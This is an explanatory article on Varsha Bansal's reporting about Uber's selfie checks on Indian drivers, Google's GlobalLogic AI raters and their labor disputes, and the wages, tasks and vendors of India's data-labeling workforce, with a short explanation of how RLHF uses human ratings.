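# Varsha Bansal's reporting on AI data workers, and the data-labeling workforce in India

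## Who Varsha Bansal is and what data work means

Varsha Bansal is an independent technology journalist who reports on AI companies and how technology changes people's working lives. Bansal worked for years from Bengaluru, covering Indians who drive and deliver for apps, and now writes from Los Angeles, increasingly about data workers. Companies pay these workers to produce, label, check or rate the data behind AI systems. The Star's *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 200,000 data workers in India's villages and small towns alone.

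There is no known story by Bansal devoted to data workers in India, and Bansal's stories on AI data work mostly concern people in the US. The Guardian investigation of September 2025 begins with a technical writer from Texas. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces that opening. Information about data labeling in India therefore comes from other reporters and researchers. Bansal's reporting on India covers a related workforce, gig workers, who take short jobs through an app and usually have no employment contract.

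### Career

Bansal started out at two Indian business dailies, The Economic Times and Mint, and then went freelance. Since then, Bansal's work has appeared in outlets including WIRED, the Guardian, TIME, Fortune, MIT Technology Review and Rest of World, according to Omidyar Network's *Varsha Bansal*. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Varsha Bansal* lists a master's degree from Georgetown University. Context's *Varsha Bansal*, written when Bansal was based in Bengaluru, lists a visiting post at the Asian College of Journalism.

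In 2022 the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that pays for reporting projects, made Bansal one of its first AI Accountability Fellows. Her project was a series on how AI and algorithms affect Indian gig workers. It started from the premise that these workers depend on an app every day to earn a living, so a technical glitch can change a life if no human steps in (Pulitzer Center, *India's Gig Workers and Algorithms*, 2022). In June 2024 Bansal won the Freelancer of the Year award from One World Media, which honors journalism from the Global South (Pulitzer Center, 2024). She then held a Knight-Bagehot Fellowship, Columbia University's program for business journalists, in 2024–25.

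### The Uber drivers whose selfies failed

Uber asks its drivers in India for selfies, sometimes several times a day, and compares each one with the picture on file. It introduced this system, called Real-Time ID Check, in India in 2017. In early 2021, a driver in the southern state of Telangana said that the app had stopped recognizing him after he shaved his head, and a courier for the food-delivery app Swiggy had a similar complaint. Bansal wanted to know how many others there were. The Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Impact of Facial Recognition on Uber Drivers* (2023) describes Bansal's attempt to find out, and the result depends heavily on the method used.

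Bansal spent weeks asking unions for affected drivers but found nobody. Bansal then wrote a short survey, translated it into Hindi, Telugu, Kannada and Punjabi, and posted it in the unions' WhatsApp and Telegram groups, where it got one or two replies in several days. At Bengaluru's airport, where hundreds of drivers wait for rides, Uber representatives stepped in to stop the interviews, though Bansal left with a few phone numbers. Bansal finally collected about 250 responses with help from journalism students, who questioned drivers in other cities, and union leaders, who pressed their members to answer. Bansal also called drivers and filled in the form for them. Removing duplicates, responses from people who did not drive for Uber (85 drove for Ola, its Indian rival), and lockouts unrelated to a selfie left 150 responses.

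Almost half of the 150 drivers said that Uber had locked them out, temporarily or permanently, over a problem with a selfie. Bansal published the finding in MIT Technology Review in December 2022, and the Pulitzer Center also carries the story as *Uber’s Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022). Many drivers blamed a beard, a haircut or a shaved head, and others blamed poor light. Adnan Taqi, a driver in Mumbai, lost 48 hours of work after taking a selfie around dusk, then lost a week after taking another while unshaven. A driver in Hyderabad described pulling over at night to find a streetlight.

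The drivers' explanations are at least technically plausible. The software turns a face into a set of points, and Jernej Kavka, an independent consultant, told Bansal that heavy facial hair can shift those points, while low light makes edges hard to detect. Bansal also cited an audit by Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain, who ran four commercial face-analysis tools on photographs of 32,184 Indian election candidates. Microsoft's tool, which Uber uses, failed to find a face in more than 1,000 of them, an error rate above 3% and the worst of the four.

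That audit measured whether the software could find a face, which is a different task from deciding whether two pictures show the same person. So it gives no error rate for Uber's check. It does show how a small error rate can coexist with a large number of annoyed drivers, though. Suppose each selfie had an independent 3% chance of failing. A driver would then be more likely than not to have at least one failure within 23 selfies, and at several selfies a day that takes a week or two. (A failed selfie need not end in a lockout, and real failures probably cluster on particular drivers and phones.)

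Uber responded only after publication. It said that no driver loses an account because of facial recognition alone. When the software flags a mismatch, it said, at least two people compare the photographs, and the process takes less than 25 seconds. It also said that the tool works despite changes in hair, and that drivers get several warnings before deactivation and can appeal. MIT Technology Review added the response and removed an opening anecdote about one driver because of it. Uber's reply weakens the claim that an algorithm alone fires drivers, but it does much less to explain why so many were locked out. Two people looking for a few seconds at a dim selfie from a scratched phone camera could easily make the same mistake as the software.

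The survey is good evidence that lockouts were common among the drivers Bansal reached, but its "almost half" figure is not an estimate for all of the roughly 600,000 Uber drivers in India. Bansal had wanted a random sample and did not get one. Drivers with a grievance had more reason to answer, especially when a union leader was asking, and this probably pushed the share up. The cleaning of the data matters less. Apart from the Ola drivers, Bansal removed only about 15 responses, and counting all of them as Uber drivers with no selfie problem would lower the share only to about 45%.

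Still, the study prompted the Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union to start collecting its own figures on unexplained lockouts. The union planned to petition Uber to stop blocking drivers without giving a proper reason.

### Violence on the job, and Urban Company

Bansal's next large story from the fellowship, the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers Are Being Stabbed, Beaten, and Abused in India* (2023), ran in WIRED that April and was less about software. WIRED spoke to 50 ride-hailing and food-delivery workers, and roughly half said they had been attacked at work. Some said the attack happened because a customer would not pay, others because of their caste or religion.

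The story opens with Priyanka Devi, an Uber driver in Delhi. While she waited for a passenger at 2 am, two men broke her window with a brick, and one slashed her neck with a broken bottle. Devi said she used an SOS button and called Uber many times, but the company responded only days later, after local news had covered the attack. Uber said it contacted her as soon as it learned of the attack, and that its records show no use of the app's emergency button afterward. Uber also said it had made up her lost earnings and helped with an insurance claim, but Devi said neither payment had reached her account. Bansal reported both accounts without settling which was right.

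A 2022 survey of 1,500 gig workers by the Center for Internet and Society, a think tank, found that one in three feared theft or assault at work, but that figure does not show how many had been attacked. Bansal's 50 interviews do concern attacks, but they are few, and WIRED did not explain in the story how it chose the people. Bansal also wrote of a "rising trend", but there are no earlier figures to compare with either number. A recurring complaint in the interviews is better supported: workers in trouble could not reach anyone at the company. A union official attributed this to job cuts during the pandemic, when Uber India laid off 600 people, a quarter of its staff, and Ola laid off more than 1,400.

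Later in 2023, Bansal reported, again for WIRED, on Urban Company, a firm that sends beauticians and other workers to customers' homes. Workers there said the company had pushed them out for missing steep targets. Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on their treatment of workers, had nonetheless rated Urban Company first in India (Fairwork, 2020). The company came first again in 2022 with seven points, while Uber and Ola scored zero, according to press coverage collected by Fairwork.

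Other reporters heard similar complaints. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*, a page on protests by women at Urban Company, one worker says the firm promised flexible hours and a maximum of ten a day when she joined in 2019, but later asked for around 13 on some days. BehanBox reported that pay remained tied to customers' ratings. In The News Minute's *Pay to join, pay to work*, a beautician describes customers who mark her down for arriving a minute or two late but keep her waiting for fifteen. These accounts don't quite contradict Fairwork's ranking, because a firm can have better written policies than its rivals and still set targets that its workers cannot meet. Ranking first among Indian platforms also didn't require meeting a very demanding standard.

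### Labeling, rating and RLHF

Bansal hypothesized that the makers of Uber's selfie check had trained it on too few kinds of faces. Parsheera thought this was possible, but said that lighting, camera angle and aging might also be to blame, and that Uber disclosed too little for anyone to tell. The hypothesis concerns training data, the examples from which a model learns. Data workers handle much of such data before a model is trained on it.

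Their oldest task is data labeling, also called annotation, which means adding tags, outlines or transcriptions to images, text, audio or video so that a model can learn from them. To label a street photograph for a driverless car, for example, a worker clicks around the edge of a pedestrian to draw an outline, then picks "pedestrian" from a list. During training, the model predicts an outline, and a program measures how far it is from the worker's version and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the difference. This process is repeated over a very large number of images. Because the worker's outline is treated as the right answer, the model also learns from any mistakes in it.

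Some projects need only a box around each object, not an outline. In *Human Touch*, the journalist Mehrotra describes watching a worker at a labeling firm in Kerala draw a box around a motorcycle and choose its name from 20 categories, including handbag, aeroplane and gun. A box is quicker to draw than an outline, but it also takes in some of the road behind the wheels.

Chatbots brought a second kind of work, done by AI raters, who score, compare or rewrite a model's answers. In the simplest case, the rater reads a question and one answer, checks the answer against written guidelines, and gives it, say, four out of five for accuracy and two for clarity. A developer may never use these scores to train the model, but can average them to see whether this month's version is better than last month's.

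Ratings can also change the model directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people have judged better. Suppose that a chatbot produces two summaries of a rental contract. Summary A gives the correct notice period, summary B invents one, and the rater picks A. On its own that choice does almost nothing. The developer gathers thousands of such choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score *r*. In the usual version, the scores translate into a predicted choice like this:

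P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. With a gap of 3 points, the figure is about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Then the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.

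Raters never see most of those new answers. The reward model scores them instead, applying the raters' habits, good and bad, to questions they never read. If hurried raters tend to prefer longer or more confident answers, the chatbot will drift towards giving such answers. This is one reason raters' working conditions matter to people who only use the product.

### Vendors and platforms

Data workers get these tasks mainly through platforms and vendors. A platform is a website or app that hands out tasks to freelancers and pays them by the task or hour. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, made the model popular, and Indians formed a large part of its workforce. A vendor is a company that employs or subcontracts data workers and sells their output to AI developers. According to Mehrotra, technology companies turned to vendors as they began to want more accuracy and security. A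 vendor can train a team for one client, check its work and keep confidential images inside one office.

Mujeeb Kolasseri, the founder of the Kerala firm, signed up to Mechanical Turk as a freelancer in 2014. A German company noticed his work there and asked him to put together a small team it could contract with directly. He then became a vendor, with six employees in his family's home.

Platform workers and vendor employees differ mostly in what they can lose. A platform worker who loses access to their account loses the job and has no on-site manager to appeal to, like the Uber drivers in Bansal's reporting. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the US, lists loss of access to work among their problems, along with unpaid training time and waiting for tasks. A vendor's employee generally has a supervisor and a regular wage, but the wage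 is not always secure, since vendors also subcontract and their clients can take a project elsewhere. The people who rate Google's AI in Bansal's later reporting are hired through vendors and are not Google employees.

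## What Bansal found about the people who rate Google's AI

Most of the raters in these stories live in the US and work for GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for the Guardian investigation of September 11, 2025. Four days later, WIRED published a story about dismissals at the company. On November 22, the Guardian published another Bansal story about data workers who tell their friends and families to stay away from AI.

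For years GlobalLogic had supplied Google with "generalist raters" to check search results, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. In 2023 it added "super raters", who usually have a master's or doctoral degree. They review and rewrite answers from Google's AI products, such as the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Generalists now work on AI too. Fraizer reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025) that GlobalLogic started with 25 super raters in May 2023 and was hiring up to 20 people a week by that summer. It had about 1,800 raters of both kinds in January 2025 and about 1,400 in May, after layoffs.

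### Rachael Sawyer's job

The Guardian investigation opens with the story of Rachael Sawyer, a Texas technical writer. In the spring of 2024, a recruiter messaged her on LinkedIn about a job with the vague title of "writing analyst". The job was to rate and moderate what Google's AI produced, some of it disturbing. Sawyer told Bansal that neither the job title nor the description had mentioned moderation. According to Tangermann's summary of the investigation, *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, nobody warned her or asked her to sign a consent form when she started.

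Fraizer had interviewed Sawyer for The Nation four months earlier and described the project in more detail. Its raters teach Google's AI to screen out hate, violence and the sexual abuse of children. At some point Sawyer did receive a waiver acknowledging that the work can harm mental health. She decided not to sign it, and GlobalLogic seems not to have pressed her.

The two accounts could both be true if the form came after the work had begun, which is how another rater remembers it. This rater, a GlobalLogic contractor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that for a long time people had no choice about doing sensitive tasks, and that a form came later, which managers said they had to sign. The claim that raters got no warning is therefore credible for people who joined early. By mid-2025 consent forms were common in the industry. Of the 160 US data workers in the union's survey, 70% said their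 employer had asked them to sign one. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused, and 62% had no mental health support from their employer.

Raters also told Bansal that the rules on hate speech had loosened, allowing Google's AI to produce things it previously could not. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report covers the raters' work at length but doesn't mention such a change, so this accusation has less outside support than the one about warnings.

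GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and later to WIRED. Google has said throughout that working conditions are the responsibility of GlobalLogic and its subcontractors because they are the employers, a position its spokesperson Courtenay Mencini repeated to WIRED.

### Pay and deadlines

Bansal reported that generalist raters start at $16 an hour and super raters at $21. A survey that the raters ran themselves found similar average pay, $17.47 for generalists and $21.85 for super raters. These figures appear in Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, which the raters addressed to executives at GlobalLogic and Google Cloud.

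The averages don't show that super raters were hired at two pay levels. Some who joined in 2023 started at $28 to $32 an hour. Bansal reported in WIRED that GlobalLogic then brought in others through staffing firms at $18 to $22, or about two-thirds as much. Fraizer found the same ratio and attributed it to the agencies' cut. The lower rate seems to have become normal. Super raters in the letter's survey earned at least $20 an hour and $21.85 on average, so no more than 23% of them could have been earning $28 or more. Of those who were promoted, 70% said they got no raise.

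Bansal's interviewees described time limits of about ten minutes a task, or 48 tasks in an eight-hour day at $2.67 each on the starting wage. One GlobalLogic contractor in the union's report spent all day checking facts, with only five minutes for each task. Another worker there said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover many of the answers they saw. Across all vendors, 69% of the surveyed workers had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

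Google can cause such time limits without setting them, if vendors compete for its work partly on speed. One contractor recalled a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project. Eidelson reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (2025) that Google says it chooses suppliers carefully and audits them against a code of conduct.

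Short deadlines matter most when the rater doesn't know the subject. One rater told Bansal about being pressed to work faster while editing answers on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. The rater imagined someone who had just received the diagnosis googling it in a parked car. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise". After that, it encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. According to Android Authority, Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which requires no medical training. That is a fair answer for some tasks, but not for checking whether a treatment works.

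Even conscientious raters can misjudge medical claims. One worker in the union's report was alarmed that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause, and called the claim "completely false". The American Academy of Neurology's 2013 guideline rated a ginkgo extract as probably effective for that disorder, though the evidence was limited. The model's answer may have overstated the treatment's benefits, but a rater who marked it as completely false would have introduced another error.

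Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, said that when raters didn't know something, managers told them to ask Gemini and move on rather than spend an hour on research. This defeats the purpose of the check, because if Gemini gives a wrong answer about a drug, it can repeat the error when the rater asks, and the rater will then score the answer as correct.

The harm a bad rating does depends on how Google uses it. Google told the Guardian that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That may well be true of the scores, which developers can use just for measurement. It is harder to reconcile with the super raters' work rewriting answers, since rewritten answers are obvious training material and would be odd to collect only for measurement. According to Fraizer, Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher who was among the first 25 super raters,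 also drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

### The dismissals

Mind Matters' *Hundreds of Google workers fired after lodging complaints* quotes Bansal's September 15 WIRED story, which reported that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products had lost their jobs. That number is equal to about one-seventh of the 1,400 raters GlobalLogic had in May. Lauzon, who was among those who lost their jobs, got an email in mid-August. He asked for a reason and was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project", according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025).

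Workers suspected that GlobalLogic was punishing them for organizing. The conflict had begun in earnest on January 21, 2025, when Levario and other union members used the company's online social channels to send all 1,800 raters a survey about pay and conditions. About two weeks later, GlobalLogic restricted their use. At a staff meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep sharing jokes and memes but said that money, days off and benefits were not appropriate to discuss with everyone. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi the next day. The head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and Levario had lost his job by 1 pm.

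GlobalLogic fired at least two more organizers that spring. Michael Bailey, another super rater, recorded a disciplinary meeting about his efforts to "rally the troops" and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. The company fired him after a team leader got into the chat and found the recording. The other organizer had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

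The recordings make the Levario case fairly strong. US law lets employers limit chatting at work, but an employer that allows talk about pets and films has to allow talk about wages too. Reports differ on what the new policy banned. Fraizer says it banned all use of the social channels during working hours, while according to the union's complaint, as Eidelson reported it, the policy banned discussing wages there. A ban on all use could be legal if GlobalLogic applied it evenly, but the manager's remarks at the meeting suggest that it did not.

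There is much less evidence connecting the August dismissals with the union. Outlook Business wrote in its headline that GlobalLogic fired the raters "for" demanding better pay, but WIRED's headline said only that the firings happened "amid" a fight over conditions, which is safer wording. GlobalLogic had already laid off hundreds of raters in the first months of the year. Comparing how many union members and other raters lost their jobs in August would be a good test, but nobody has published that comparison.

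WIRED also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was building an AI system to do the rating. Such a system could work much like the reward model in RLHF. Workers had noticed signs that their work was being automated, and one told AWU-CWA and TechEquity of being asked to rate an AI's attempts at rating AI. The documents make it likely that the company wanted to automate at least some of the work, but they don't show that the system was good enough to replace anyone by August. Workers also said that GlobalLogic kept hiring while it cut staff, which fits a plan to replace higher-paid raters with lower-paid ones at least as well as it fits automation.

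### The labor board cases

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the right of US employees to discuss their pay and act together, whether or not they have a recognized union. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a charge with the board on February 18, 2025, over Levario's firing and the social-channels policy. That case was still open in late December, according to the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025). The union filed another charge on May 30, alleging unlawful discharge. The NLRB lists that case as open too, and neither docket shows a decision. Both charges predate the August dismissals, so neither concerns the 200 raters in the WIRED headline.

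Politics explains only part of the delay. President Trump fired a board member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025, which left the board without enough members to rule. But the members rule only on appeal, after agency staff have investigated a charge and argued it before an agency judge, so their absence would not by itself have stopped an investigation.

The board had resumed ruling by April 8, 2026, when it found that Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain over a group of workers at another vendor, Accenture. Alphabet Workers Union (2026) welcomed the decision. Google said it would appeal because it does not control those workers' terms of employment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*. The decision doesn't settle the case of GlobalLogic's raters, whose charges name GlobalLogic and Hitachi as joint employers, not Google. If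 the raters win, the board can order the two companies to change the policy and reinstate people with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages.

### Why some raters avoid AI

The data workers in Bansal's November story advise people close to them not to use AI, and some have banned their children from using it. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarizes their reasons for distrusting it, which come largely from their own working conditions: vague instructions, little training, deadlines too short for careful work, medical answers they weren't qualified to judge, and biases that nobody corrected.

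The industry doesn't really dispute that chatbots make mistakes and that people trust them too much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that AI "should be the tech that you don't trust that much". A separate Guardian investigation found that AI Overviews misreported what liver test results mean, which could lead seriously ill people to think they were fine. Google removed the overviews for those questions.

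SlashGear's writer has also done rating work and had the same trouble with deadlines, but would not tell people to stop using AI. The writer points out that raters are only one part of how developers test a model. One GlobalLogic worker in the union's report advised people only to double-check everything.

Raters also see an unusual sample of what a model produces. Part of the job is to provoke failures, for example by trying to get a chatbot to break its own rules on offensive content. Someone who does this all day will see far more bad answers than a person asking for a recipe, rather as a mechanic sees mostly broken cars. This makes raters good witnesses to how carefully companies check their models, and less good ones on how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer. (Their doubts also concern the models of 2025.)

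### How far the evidence reaches

Ten interviews can establish that something happened at GlobalLogic, especially when recordings or documents back them up, but not how common it was. People who talk to a reporter about their employer, often at some risk, are more likely to have a grievance than colleagues who don't.

The union's survey helps less with this than its size suggests. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested it on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed supporting organizations "working to build worker power" as one goal, which would attract dissatisfied workers. The 160 respondents also worked for 28 different vendors, so only some of them were at GlobalLogic. Several of the same people also appear in more than one source. Sawyer spoke to both Fraizer and Bansal, Levario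 spoke to Eidelson, Fraizer and Bansal, and Lauzon appears in both the WIRED story and the union's report. Their accounts are consistent, but they don't count as separate confirmations.

Still, the survey ran from April to July 2025, before Bansal published any of her stories on the raters, so her coverage can't have shaped the answers. The complaints also predate GlobalLogic's troubles. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that when Gemini was still called Bard, Bloomberg interviewed raters at two other Google vendors, Appen and Accenture, who described frantic deadlines and pay as low as $14 an hour. Low pay and rushed work are probably not limited to the people Bansal reached.

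These findings may not apply to India. The wages are American, and a data worker in India can't take an Indian employer to the NLRB. Deadlines, unclear guidelines and exposure to disturbing material could well be similar where Indian workers do the same kind of task for the same client, since those conditions depend more on the project than on the country. Showing this would require interviews, contracts or task guidelines from India. GlobalLogic is also only a small part of Google's contractor workforce. Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten vendors.

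## Data labeling in India: tasks, employers and pay

Data workers in India do most of the kinds of work described so far, and some now also film themselves doing manual jobs so robots can learn to copy them. The reporting on them comes from AFP, NPR, the New York Times and several Indian outlets, not from Bansal.

### From road markings to cancer scans

Much of the work is still marking things in pictures. Indu Nadarajan, who has a master's degree in mathematics, labels road markings, headlights and animals for driverless cars in a small-town office in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, according to an AFP story in The Star. In the eastern state of Jharkhand, Anju Kumari labels ATM footage frame by frame to train a model to tell burglars from customers. ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida*, a 2026 report from two satellite cities of Delhi, describes a 23-year-old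 who draws boxes around parcel-carrying drones in hundreds of videos a day. Workers at another firm there label ten-second clips of cats for a client building a lost-and-found service for pets.

Some workers record or transcribe speech. In BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs On Women's Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour*, Saumya Kalia describes Muskan, a former teacher in Mumbai who records medical scripts at home for a women's health chatbot. At Desicrew, a vendor based in Chennai, much of the AI work is transcribing recorded speech, according to the BBC's *Why AI is being trained in rural India*.

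Other workers judge what a model has produced. When a shopping model confuses a blue denim jacket with a navy shirt, Dhanalakshmi Vijay of the vendor NextWealth corrects it, and her correction is used in further training. Business Insider, quoted in The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*, describes workers who mark content as "helpful" and "natural-sounding", or as rambling, robotic or offensive. This work is AI rating, which GlobalLogic's workers also do in the US.

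The medical tasks require the most training. Sushovan Das, a dentist, leads 35 people at the vendor iMerit who train an American client's model to read ultrasound and X-ray reports and determine whether a cancer has spread nearby or to distant parts of the body. Rohini Mohan interviewed Das for the Straits Times article *AI data jobs attract highly skilled Indians*, which is also on iMerit's website. In Kochi, a worker named Chandran outlines organs on fetal ultrasound scans and flags anomalies, according to a Mint story on Magzter.

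### Filming manual work for robots

A robot that folds towels has to learn how hands move, and the internet has far less material on that than on how people write. Developers so buy "egocentric data", which is video shot from the viewpoint of the person doing the job. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife in Chennai, straps a smartphone to her head and slices mangoes for Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the US. An app plays a loud "hands not detected" alert when her hands leave the frame. AFP reported her story in *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, published by Hürriyet Daily News. Objectways also films in fake apartments and changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours to vary the footage for clients.

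Some Objectways staff do the chores with robotic claws instead of their hands, so that the recorded movements are ones a robot's gripper can make. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a man using the claws to screw bottle lids on and off, which the team repeats about 100 times. The company also pays Americans to film their housework, because a robot that has learned to grip India's steel plates may crush a ceramic one.

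People who wear the cameras don't always know why. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in the city of Karur, had worn one three times before NPR's reporter told her that the footage would train robots to do her job. The American staffing company Instawork did tell market traders in Bengaluru about the robots, and several traders said it had also told them that the robots might eventually do their kind of work. But it put nothing in writing, according to *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026). One grocer had worn the camera for five days and received two days' pay.

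### Four vendors and the platforms

iMerit and NextWealth are the most alike. Each has about 5,000 employees, mostly graduates at iMerit, and each puts much of its work in smaller Indian cities, where staff and space cost less. NextWealth has 11 offices and gets about 70% of its work from the US. Both train people at length. One NextWealth team spent one to three months learning about branded sneakers before it could teach a model to spot counterfeits. iMerit adds doctors and scholars to a project when it needs them, and because senior surgeons are expensive, it has them teach experienced labelers a narrow subject, such as the anatomy of the gut, rather than do the labeling themselves.

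Objectways employs 2,600 people and hired 300 of them in a single month, according to The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans*, a New York Times story from the summer of 2026. Its office staff check video from robots and driverless cars, and freelancers film at home.

Indika AI, a Mumbai company founded in 2021, relies more on specialists hired as needed. Its Flexi Bench lists 70,000 people, about 80% of them in India, whom it can hire part-time when a project needs a radiologist or a lawyer. Because these are potential hires, the figure isn't comparable to iMerit's 5,000 employees.

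In BehanBox's *Living In A Ghost World, These Data Workers Make the Internet Possible*, researchers describe clients who refuse to pay platform workers for a 500-row spreadsheet because one entry is wrong. Some vendors hire thousands of workers before there is any work, to look big enough to win a contract, and the recruits then wait unpaid for weeks or months.

### Machines take the easy cases

Once a model has learned from enough labeled street images, it can draw the boxes on new ones. A worker then only has to check the boxes and fix the bad ones, which is much quicker than drawing them all. Developers can also use models to generate artificial training examples. Both methods reduce the demand for simple tags, so hard cases, such as an unusual scan or an ambiguous clause in a contract, make up a larger share of the work left for people.

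Mohan found this change at several vendors. Indika's software sorts prescriptions by drug and tags the plaintiff and defendant in court orders, jobs that people used to do by hand. Shradha Mathur, a law student, went from training an Indika model on potholes to training another on legal contracts. Language expertise has also become more valuable. Arvind Jha, who runs an IT company, told ThePrint about a project to read Trihut, a script that was used for centuries in Bihar's court records and that very few people can still read.

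iMerit's founder, Radha Basu, told Mohan that "the era of easy AI tasks is mostly over". That is too strong. Rohan Agrawal, who heads the vendor Cogito Tech, said in Outlook Business' *Indians Behind The Global AI Boom Are Being Squeezed Out* that low-value work still exists but at lower prices, and that Cogito has moved towards experts. Yet at Anolytics, Cogito's sister company, ThePrint found workers still marking highways, cats and dogs in 2026.

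Robotics has also created new, fairly simple work. An Objectways manager told the New York Times that 200 people can get through 70 hours of video a day, while clients send 1,000 hours. Keeping up would take about 2,900 people, more than the company's entire staff. The backlog may not last, since models will probably learn to pre-label robot video as they did with street scenes.

### From 100 people to 30

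Sridhar Mitta, NextWealth's founder, told Mohan that the number of people a project needs has fallen from 100 to 30, but that AI work has expanded so much that jobs are growing overall. A vendor whose teams shrank that much would need 3.3 times as many projects to keep employment level. Mitta gave no count of projects, so his claim about job growth can't be checked directly.

Headcounts are a rough test of Mitta's claim. iMerit had about 5,500 employees when Mehrotra visited, around 2022, and about 5,000 in Mohan's later story. It seems to have found enough new work to make up for most of the automation, but not enough to grow. Objectways is clearly growing. Mitta could well be right about the industry, but robot footage may account for much of the increase, and Mitta, as an employer, has an interest in being optimistic.

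Growth in total jobs wouldn't help everyone who did the old ones. A new job checking robot video in Karur is little help to a freelancer in Ranchi, 1,000 miles away, who has lost the simple tasks. Vikrant Kashyap, who transcribed audio and labeled video from home in Ranchi, told Outlook Business that two years earlier he could easily earn 20,000 to 22,000 rupees a month. By the time he quit, similar tasks paid 17,000 to 19,000 at best, about 14% less, and on some days there were none. His is only one account, but it fits what Agrawal said about prices.

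### What the pay figures measure

AFP's range of $275 to $550 a month covers employees of NextWealth, not Indian data workers in general. A month of 26 eight-hour days has 208 hours, so the range works out at about $1.32 to $2.64 an hour. Other reports give wages, advertised rates or costs, and these are easy to mix up:

| Who | What the figure measures | Reported figure | Per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
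| NextWealth employees | Monthly wage | $275–$550 | $1.32–$2.64 | The Star, from AFP |
| Objectways office staff, entry level | Monthly wage | $210–$260 | $1.01–$1.25 | The Star, from the New York Times |
| Anolytics labelers | Monthly wage | Rs 10,000–15,000 | Rs 48–72 | ThePrint |
| People filming at home for Objectways | Pay for usable video | $2.50 an hour | $2.50 | The Star, from the New York Times |
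| Indika's part-time specialists | Base rate | $3–$6 an hour | $3–$6 | Mohan |
| Indian annotation specialists | What they "cost" | $5–$7 an hour | $5–$7 | Mohan |

Anolytics pays the least in the table. Its wages are about $100 to $170 a month at 90 to 100 rupees to the dollar, and a worker with four years in the industry was making only 17,000 rupees. About four years earlier, labelers in other states had given Mehrotra the same range of 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that pay for simple labeling has fallen after inflation, because the offices and regions differ.

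Filming chores at home pays twice as much per hour of usable footage as an office job at Objectways pays per hour. If the company rejected half of what someone filmed, they would earn $1.25 per hour of filming, the top of the office range. They would also have no guarantee of work the next week.

The gap between NextWealth's wages and the $5 to $7 figure doesn't show the vendor's profit. Mohan gives no source for that figure and doesn't say who bears the cost. If it is the price to a client, it has to cover much more than the labeler's wage. For example, if a vendor bills $6 for an hour of labeling and pays the labeler $2, the remaining $4 must cover the wages of whoever checks the labels, the team leader's salary, the office, the software, and pay for weeks without a project or months spent studying sneakers. The two figures may also describe different workers, because Mohan's is for the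 equivalent of an American specialist who costs $25 to $35 an hour. Calculating a margin would require the contract price and the payroll for the same project.

Specialists' pay is even harder to determine. Indika's $3 an hour for a lawyer or radiologist is barely above the top of NextWealth's range. Mint's *Meet Indian experts training AI models* (2025) found companies advertising 900 to 1,500 rupees an hour, or roughly $10 to $17, for part-time clinical annotation. Advertisements tend to show the best offers, and Indika's figure is a base rate, so a typical specialist could earn between Indika's rate and the advertised ones.

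### How many people do this work

The most common estimate of India's data-labeling workforce, 70,000 full-time and part-time workers, dates from about 2020. It comes from *Data Annotation* (2021) by NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade association, though Mohan attributes it to a 2025 report. The Wire's *India’s data workers* gives 50,000 freelancers and 20,000 full-time employees for 2024, citing the staffing company TeamLease, and the news site Context uses the same split. These figures add up to exactly 70,000, so they probably repeat the earlier estimate.

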